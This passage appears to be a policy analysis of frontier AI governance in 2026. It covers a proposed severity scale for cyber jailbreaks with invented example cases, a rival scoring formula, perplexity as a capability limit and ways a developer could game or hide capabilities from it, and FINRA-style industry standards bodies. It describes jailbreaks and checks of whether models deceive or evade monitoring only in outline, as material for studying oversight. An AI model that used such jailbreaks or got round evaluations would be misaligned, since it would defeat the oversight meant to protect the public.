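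Companies also use different kinds of threshold. Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe levels of capability, such as giving a novice significant help towards making a known biological weapon. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, which depends partly on what people could already do with other tools. xAI's framework of August 2025 used scores for some risks; for example, the model was to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous biology questions. xAI's numbers are the easiest for an outsider to check, although a low score on one set of questions may reveal little about what a determined attacker could do with the model. The dispute of 12 June involved much the same choice. Anthropic compared its model with others, which would count heavily under Meta's test, but the administration was looking at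 the capability of the model itself.

Companies have made different promises about what they will do if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its earlier promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Both positions are understandable in a race, but they mean that an official cannot tell from one developer's framework alone how that developer will treat its next dangerous model, because that depends partly on what its rivals have released by then.

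## Agreeing on a measurement: jailbreak severity and model capability

Safety frameworks use different kinds of threshold, so two companies can examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions while each follows its own rules. A common standard solves this problem only if competent assessors, working separately from the same evidence, would get about the same result. Otherwise, a company's treatment depends on who assesses it.

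Simple agreement rates can make a measure look better than it is. Suppose two assessors grade the same 100 jailbreaks, each calls ten of them severe, and they agree on 84 of the 100. That sounds good, but two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 82. Statisticians correct for luck with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

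kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Each assessor called ten jailbreaks severe, but they agreed on only two of them, and severe findings are the most likely to lead to a restriction.

In the second half of 2026, developers proposed a scale for grading individual jailbreaks and a measure of a model's overall capability.

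### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July, just after the controls on Fable 5 ended. The scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

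- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. A jailbreak scores lower if an expert has to sift its output for the few results that work.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
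- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, since hacking expertise comes under capability gain.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

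The four scores add up to a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if the technique became more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

Assessors may raise a score but not lower it, which makes it harder for a company to understate its own problem. But letting them raise scores makes the scale less repeatable, because two assessors who agree on all four axes can still publish different levels.

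### Two invented cases

Suppose a student gets a model to point out a well-known flaw in an old version of web server software. Any free scanner finds the same flaw, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0. It stays at CJS-0 even if the student posts the technique online for anyone to find.

A grave case would be a technique on a public forum that reliably gets a model to find unknown flaws in many kinds of industrial control software and produce working attacks on them. No other available tool could do this, and someone with no particular skill at using language models could copy the technique. It would get the top score on all four axes and be rated CJS-4.

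Assessors would probably agree on both cases. They would find it harder to agree if a trusted researcher had found the second technique and told only the developer. Discoverability would drop to 0 and the total would fall, although the model could do as much harm as before. The lower total makes sense as a measure of urgency, but the assessor has to guess how long the secret will last. An assessor who expected criminals to find the same technique within a week could reasonably give a higher score.

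Capability gain is harder still to score consistently, because attackers' tools keep improving. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when nothing else could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

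A given jailbreak will therefore score lower each year as public models improve. An official who watched only the scores could think the situation was improving even as criminals got better tools. The zero rule makes this worse. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak of Fable 5 might have scored 0 for capability gain, in which case the assessor would have stopped before considering breadth, the axis closest to the administration's worry about what else the model might do.

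Severity levels are useful to officials once rules attach consequences to them. For example, a government could require developers to report a CJS-4 jailbreak the same day and restrict the affected model until the jailbreak is fixed, but let them handle a CJS-1 through their usual process. Governments and companies have long had similar rules for software flaws.

### Lessons from software flaws

Anthropic explicitly modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor answers questions such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack requires a login, and how badly it would damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. A published formula turns the answers into a score. Scores of 9.0 or above are critical,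 including Log4Shell's 10.

A US government advisory council commissioned CVSS and in 2005 handed it to FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Others then attached consequences to its scores. Under the payment card industry's security rules, a merchant fails its external scan if any flaw found scores 4.0 or more. In 2019 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered US federal agencies to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. This is good evidence that officials can adopt a scale they do not run, although a government body had commissioned this one.

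The evidence on whether assessors agree is mixed. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored several parts of the system inconsistently, even for common kinds of flaw. When 59 participants later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. *Can the Common Vulnerability Scoring System be Trusted?* (Johnson et al., 2018) compared scores in five leading databases and found them relatively consistent, apart from a few dimensions. Database staff may score more consistently because, unlike many ordinary users, they score flaws all day and follow house rules.

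Assessors will probably disagree more over a jailbreak scale than over CVSS. To score a vulnerability with CVSS, an engineer can check the software to see whether an attack requires a login. To score capability gain, an assessor has to compare what attackers could do with and without the jailbreak, which requires knowing what every other available tool can do. Anthropic's appendix includes scores for several example jailbreaks, but people who helped write the scale assigned them. A better test would be to give the same unpublished cases to assessors from rival companies, CAISI and independent security firms, and measure how often they agree.

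CVSS scores have also been a poor guide to actual harm. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 that could leak private encryption keys from web servers, scored only 5.0 under the version then in use. FIRST warns users not to treat the basic score, which measures severity, as a measure of risk. The same US agency noted that attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of known flaws, and in 2021 it created a catalogue of the flaws attackers were known to be using, with deadlines for fixing them. A similar catalogue of jailbreaks that criminals had used would be a valuable check on the CJS scale.

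### The scale's partners and a rival formula

Quartz reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others were helping to write the scale. Adopting it would be a much bigger step, since a company would have to publish the level of each serious jailbreak or let that level determine what it does next. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Those reports could be used to test the scale.

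A different approach comes from 0DIN, a programme started by Mozilla that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, BM is the share of tested models it affects, RT reflects how well the jailbreak carries over to other subjects, and FD reflects how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak with 0.5 for both RT and FD scores 7.0 if it works on all the vendors and models tested, and 3.65 if it works on one vendor out of five and one model out of ten.

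The vendor and model terms are counts, so assessors who test the same models should agree on them. But 0DIN's formula and the CJS scale can rank the same findings in opposite orders. The formula rates a jailbreak as more serious when it works on every company's models, while the CJS scale rates it as less serious if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

### How perplexity works

A jailbreak score does not help decide when a developer should stop making its models more capable. For that, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a single number, perplexity. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, that developers should use it to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure as part of a wider proposal for agreed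 limits on capability. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token from those before it. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give it text it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

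log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is also known as pretraining loss. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

For example, on a four-token piece of code, Model A gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83. Its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. Model B gave every correct token a probability of 0.5, so its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2.

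OpenAI published log-perplexity for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen only from about 2.7 to 2.1 since GPT-3.5, so small differences in perplexity correspond to large differences in capability.

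The recent pace of improvement makes it hard for a committee to set a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, it would fall by another 0.23 in 18 months, the shortest time ISO normally allows for writing a standard. That equals the drop from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. However, the newer rate rests on less than a year of data, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

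Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He also listed four difficulties: comparing companies, connecting perplexity to tests that people can act on, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low perplexity can go.

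### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

His main objection is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

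| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Outsiders cannot recalculate Anthropic's internal scores, but few people would dispute that o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o.

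Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. His third is that a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress. A company might, for instance, take a smaller pretrained model and do much more reinforcement learning on it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods and then make a sudden jump once the limit rose.

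In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. This suggests a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The slowdown might also be smaller, because a real limit would give developers much stronger reasons to improve everything else. Even so, halving the pace would be a substantial effect for such a simple rule.

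Loss can also overstate progress. OpenAI's perplexity figures show a sharp acceleration in 2026, but two broad capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December: models may differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. If this tentative hypothesis is right, an official who relied on perplexity could overestimate how quickly models were becoming more useful or more dangerous.

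### Gaming the number

Measuring perplexity requires no judgment once everyone has agreed on the text and the method, but choosing the method is difficult. Suppose one company's model treats "unbelievable" as a single token with probability 1/8, while another's splits it into three tokens with probability 1/2 each. Both models give the whole word the same probability, yet their log-perplexities per token are 2.08 and 0.69. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov made this adjustment and got much the same result with web text, code and other material.

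Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero has no finite value. A company could manipulate the measurement less blatantly. If model B in the earlier example gave one of its four tokens a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5, its perplexity would rise from 2 to about 9.5, making it look much weaker than model A.

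An auditor could catch the obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model a little extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. But Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that the line between gaming the measure and legitimate research is sometimes unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would make its perplexity harder to interpret. They still favour a limit as one part of a larger scheme, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They also think such a party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set, which would make companies much easier to compare.

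### What officials need from a measure

Officials need a measure that different assessors can repeat, that companies cannot easily manipulate and that tracks actual harm. Assessors can repeat a perplexity measurement, at least if they share a test set and developers are honest, but perplexity is only loosely connected to harm. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity values. The CJS scale is much closer to harm because it is based on what an attacker gains, but assessing that takes a lot of judgment.

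Legislators have already tried a highly repeatable measure, training compute, which is the number of calculations used to train a model. California's law on frontier developers applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on pretraining scale were at risk because companies were turning to other ways of improving their models. Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If so, a law written for the most capable models may not cover several of them, even though everyone can agree on how to count operations.

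Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced the same trade-off in defining which uses of compute make AI more capable. They wanted a definition that experts would apply consistently and that companies couldn't evade by relabelling their work. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but a limit would then also restrict safety research. They chose a narrower definition and accepted that it would sometimes wrongly count harmless work, which they considered better than missing dangerous work. Officials grading jailbreaks might reasonably make the same choice, since an unnecessary investigation usually does less harm than a missed CJS-4.

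Kaplan would rather combine several measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of the company's own figures on AI's share of research, the oversight of its AI agents and its use of compute. Such measures are closer to what people fear than perplexity is, and it is harder for a company to game all of them at once. But they depend on internal records and models that outsiders cannot see, so Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the companies.

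Even a perfect measure would not determine where to set the limits. Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Constantin noted that they gave no number for the first limit and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

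## A standards body run by the companies

Once companies have agreed on a standard, somebody has to update the tests, decide which models they cover and deal with any developer that fails them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a private organisation to do this for frontier AI. They want to base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers in the United States, though most of FINRA's power comes from federal law.

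### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation with more than 3,200 member firms. Congress provided for associations of this kind in 1938, and FINRA was formed in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Almost any firm that wants to sell shares or bonds to the American public must join. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983. Before then, a firm could instead deal directly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets.

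FINRA writes its own rules, but most need SEC approval to take effect. It files each proposed change with the SEC, which publishes the text, invites comments and normally has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open a longer review. The process can take up to 240 days. To approve a rule, the SEC must find it consistent with the securities laws, which forbid FINRA from discriminating unfairly between firms or burdening competition without good reason. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules.

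FINRA's examiners visit member firms on a regular cycle and see the riskier ones more often. They can demand documents and testimony from any member and its staff, and someone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. If they find a violation, the case can go through five stages:

1. FINRA's enforcement staff investigate, then either settle with the firm or file a written complaint.
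2. A panel made up of a hearing officer whom FINRA employs and, usually, two people from the industry hears the evidence and decides.
3. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with members from inside and outside the industry.
4. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the case. The SEC considers the evidence afresh and can cancel or reduce the penalty.
5. If the firm still objects, it can go to a federal court of appeals.

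Penalties range from reprimands and fines to suspension and expulsion. Because membership is compulsory, an expelled firm usually has to leave the business.

This system does well on all four parts of predictability. A broker can read the rules and the published guidelines on penalties, learns of a charge in writing, gets a hearing, and usually has weeks or months of warning before a rule changes. But these protections apply only to FINRA's actions. The SEC, the Justice Department and state regulators can still bring their own cases against a broker that has satisfied FINRA.

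### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, has spent several years arguing in court that Congress had no right to give FINRA, a private body, power over who may work in the brokerage industry. In March 2022 FINRA ordered Alpine to pay $2.3 million and expelled it for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. While Alpine's appeal within FINRA was pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm, alleging that it had disobeyed the first decision, and Alpine sued.

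Two of Alpine's arguments matter most for AI. The first relies on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to a private body unless a public authority keeps control of how that body uses it. The second relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. FINRA chooses its own officials, but the clause requires people who wield significant federal authority to take office in one of a few prescribed ways, such as nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate.

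In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with Alpine that FINRA probably violated the nondelegation doctrine by expelling a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024). It barred any expulsion of Alpine from taking effect until the SEC had finished its review. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue and rejected the Appointments Clause challenge at that stage. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that the majority twice mentioned the caveat that FINRA was enforcing its own rules against Alpine, not federal law. A case about federal law might have ended differently. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the whole expedited proceeding.

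Alpine asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Justice Department opposed the request. The department called the case an "especially poor vehicle for review" because Alpine had already won on nondelegation, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). The justices declined to hear it, and the dispute went back to the trial court.

On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts, holding that it was a private entity under sufficient SEC oversight, as AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reported. In the eighth, Alpine claimed that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury. Howell said her court had no jurisdiction over that claim and Alpine would have to take it straight to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to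 Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine said it would appeal. FINRA's structure stands for now, but the 2024 ruling makes it risky for FINRA to expel a member before the SEC has reviewed the case.

The right to a jury trial could still be a problem for such a body. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. In *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy*, Ryan (2026) raises the same jury objection to FINRA and to two similar bodies, which oversee company auditors and horse racing.

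### What the case means for an AI body

These precedents would pose little risk to a voluntary AI standards body, because it would hold no government power. They would become a problem if Congress required developers to get the body's approval before selling a model. The Cato Institute warns that expelling a developer or blocking a release could then determine whether a company may bring a product to market, with billions of dollars at stake. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) goes further, arguing that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law without properly appointed officers.

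The Washington Examiner article, which supports an AI version of FINRA, suggests avoiding the problem by delegating "expertise, not sovereignty." The private body would test models, and a federal agency would make any decision with legal force. Case law gives this some support. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a private non-profit company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund, largely because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions.

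That principle is harder to follow in AI than in finance because AI develops faster. Suppose the private body fails a model and the agency takes six months to review the result. If the developer may sell the model in the meantime, the failed test has protected nobody. If the developer must wait, the private body has in effect blocked the model by itself, and six months is a long time for a frontier model. The agency would need its own experts to confirm or overturn the result within days.

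The lack of such experts in government is a main argument for using a private body. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises the argument by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas that the government knows less about AI than the labs do and that its procedures are either too slow or "ad hoc, arbitrary". Frazier finds this argument for delegation serious but incomplete, since audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed and raises constitutional problems. A small expert staff in the supervising agency might be enough, because checking somebody else's test takes less work than designing and running one. But an agency that only signed off on results would be open to Alpine's argument.

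### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for an AI standards body on 14 July 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that the United States set up a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight, much like FINRA. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to pay top researchers and buy enough computing power to test large models.

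The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. A model that reached the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Frontier Labs would be encouraged, but not at first required, to publish technical details of their models, keep strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The scheme could cover foreign models and also open ones, which the White House framework of August left out.

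At first, developers would voluntarily share a frontier model for review up to 30 days before releasing it. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests. Reviewers would look at a model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and at whether AI agents tried to deceive people or get around safeguards. Hassabis also wanted them to check practices such as watermarking AI-generated images. After release, the developer would work with the body to fix any critical vulnerability.

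Once the assessment had proved effective, developers would have to pass it before deploying a frontier model in the US market. Hassabis thought this step "could quickly follow". He also suggested the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough.

The proposal would give developers published criteria and a single place to take a model, both of which Anthropic and OpenAI lacked in June. It specifies which models need a test much more clearly than what counts as passing. A benchmark can show that a model is very good at finding software flaws, but not what level of skill is too high or how strong the safeguards around such a model must be. Hassabis left those questions to the assessment protocol, and did not explain who would decide when the protocol was ready to become compulsory. Making the test compulsory would almost certainly need an act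 of Congress. It would also in effect create a licence, and the president said in June that his executive order created no licensing requirement.

### The Bessent plan and the stalled order

The Trump administration was already working on something similar. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. According to Claims Journal's version of the report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had to satisfy both AI companies that found the government's treatment of them inconsistent and Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking. Both industries would help set the safety standards.

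Giving banks a share in writing the standards would have been a useful check on the developers. Banks buy AI models and also suffer when criminals use them, so they have reasons to want the tests neither too strict nor too lax. The choice of the SEC is harder to understand because, although it has supervised a private regulator for decades, it has no experience in judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The report left open how the body would raise money, what it would test and what the SEC would do.

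For a few days, Hassabis's plan appeared to have momentum. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised it. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems, and a fall in AI-related shares led officials to speed up their work on clearer rules. But the release also gave opponents an argument. David Sacks, the White House adviser, took it as evidence that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models.

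The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but accounts differ on why it went no further. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, both of whom had questioned new AI regulation. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and both may be true, since opposition from two such powerful executives would have helped any official who already disliked the idea.

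According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. The companies had wanted a body with federal oversight, but officials now wanted an agreement first. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections, so the companies had nowhere else to get a mandate.

### SAFA

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported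 that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

According to 李, SAFA would have four main tasks. It would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would turn labs' existing voluntary promises into specific practices, which would fill the largest gap in the pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors.

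The working group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The names for the senior posts included:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026;
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden;
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state;
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor.

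The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). They had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer have been under consideration. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the model evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, a CAISI adviser and OpenAI Foundation board member.

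The list is well balanced politically, which would help a body that has to deal with more than one administration. The two scientists are among the best-known people in the field, but appointing either would require conflict-of-interest rules. METR might apply for approval under standards that Barnes helped write, and Christiano would be advising on tests for OpenAI's models while sitting on the board of its foundation.

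In September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, which already tests models for the government, lacked the resources to keep up, and they wanted to add to its tests. The group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work, or agreed on membership rules. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determined which models needed evaluation, and Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round unless their models became more capable. Some people in the industry feared that this would let three companies set an entry barrier for their competitors. Stan added that the plan set out no enforcement powers.

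One person who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work told The Information that a new body might not solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating institutions. The criticism has some merit, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already belong to the Forum and could have tried to strengthen its powers. A separate organisation makes more sense if it can include people from outside the companies and impose duties that the Forum's other members would refuse.

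Five days after the SAFA report, Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment. According to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026), Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". Zuckerberg helped present the pact and Huang's company signed it, so both men evidently objected to a new regulator and not to every common rule. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

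SAFA would fit well with this pact, whose signatories promised to use outside auditors but did not agree on who was qualified or what the auditors should check. SAFA could set standards for both. But as of early December, the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a charter, so they will have to move quickly to meet even the later date.

### Three designs compared

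| | FINRA | Hassabis plan | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Voluntary at first, later a legal requirement | Private agreement |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who serve the public | Any developer with a model above the threshold | Undecided; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside at first |
| Funding | Mostly members' fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |
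| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions, expulsion | None at first; later, no US deployment without a pass | Not announced |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government; no agency named | None |

SAFA borrows FINRA's idea that an industry can write and run its own rules, but it leaves out the statute and the public supervisor. It could still gain some power through contracts. Members could agree to pay penalties, for example, or let SAFA name any company that broke the rules. A large customer could refuse to buy from a developer that had left. These measures are weaker than the threat of expulsion from an industry, because a developer that quits SAFA can keep selling its models.

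With SAFA in place on 12 June, Anthropic might have had an approved auditor's report on Fable 5's safeguards, and a reporting rule might have required Amazon's finding to go through an agreed procedure with a known deadline. That might have calmed the officials. But the Commerce Secretary could still have sent the same letter, because SAFA would have had no legal standing to object. Even a full copy of FINRA would not solve this by itself, because brokers in good standing with FINRA still answer to other authorities. Congress would also have to specify how passing an assessment affects the Commerce Department's powers.

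### Five questions about the design

On 23 July, while a public-private body still looked likely, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy set out five unresolved questions in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The questions concern independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Nguyen had been the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. All three thought that a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer and that the questions were no reason for delay.

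It is difficult for a standards body to be independent of the companies that fund it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. Supporters of a FINRA for AI can fairly reply that an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, but a broker can't take its fees to a competitor of FINRA, so a compulsory levy removes much of the pressure to please those who pay it. SAFA, however, would depend on members who are free to leave. If three companies shared its costs equally, one resignation would remove a third of its budget. FINRA also requires public governors to outnumber industry ones, although this protection can weaken if the public governors develop conflicts of interest.

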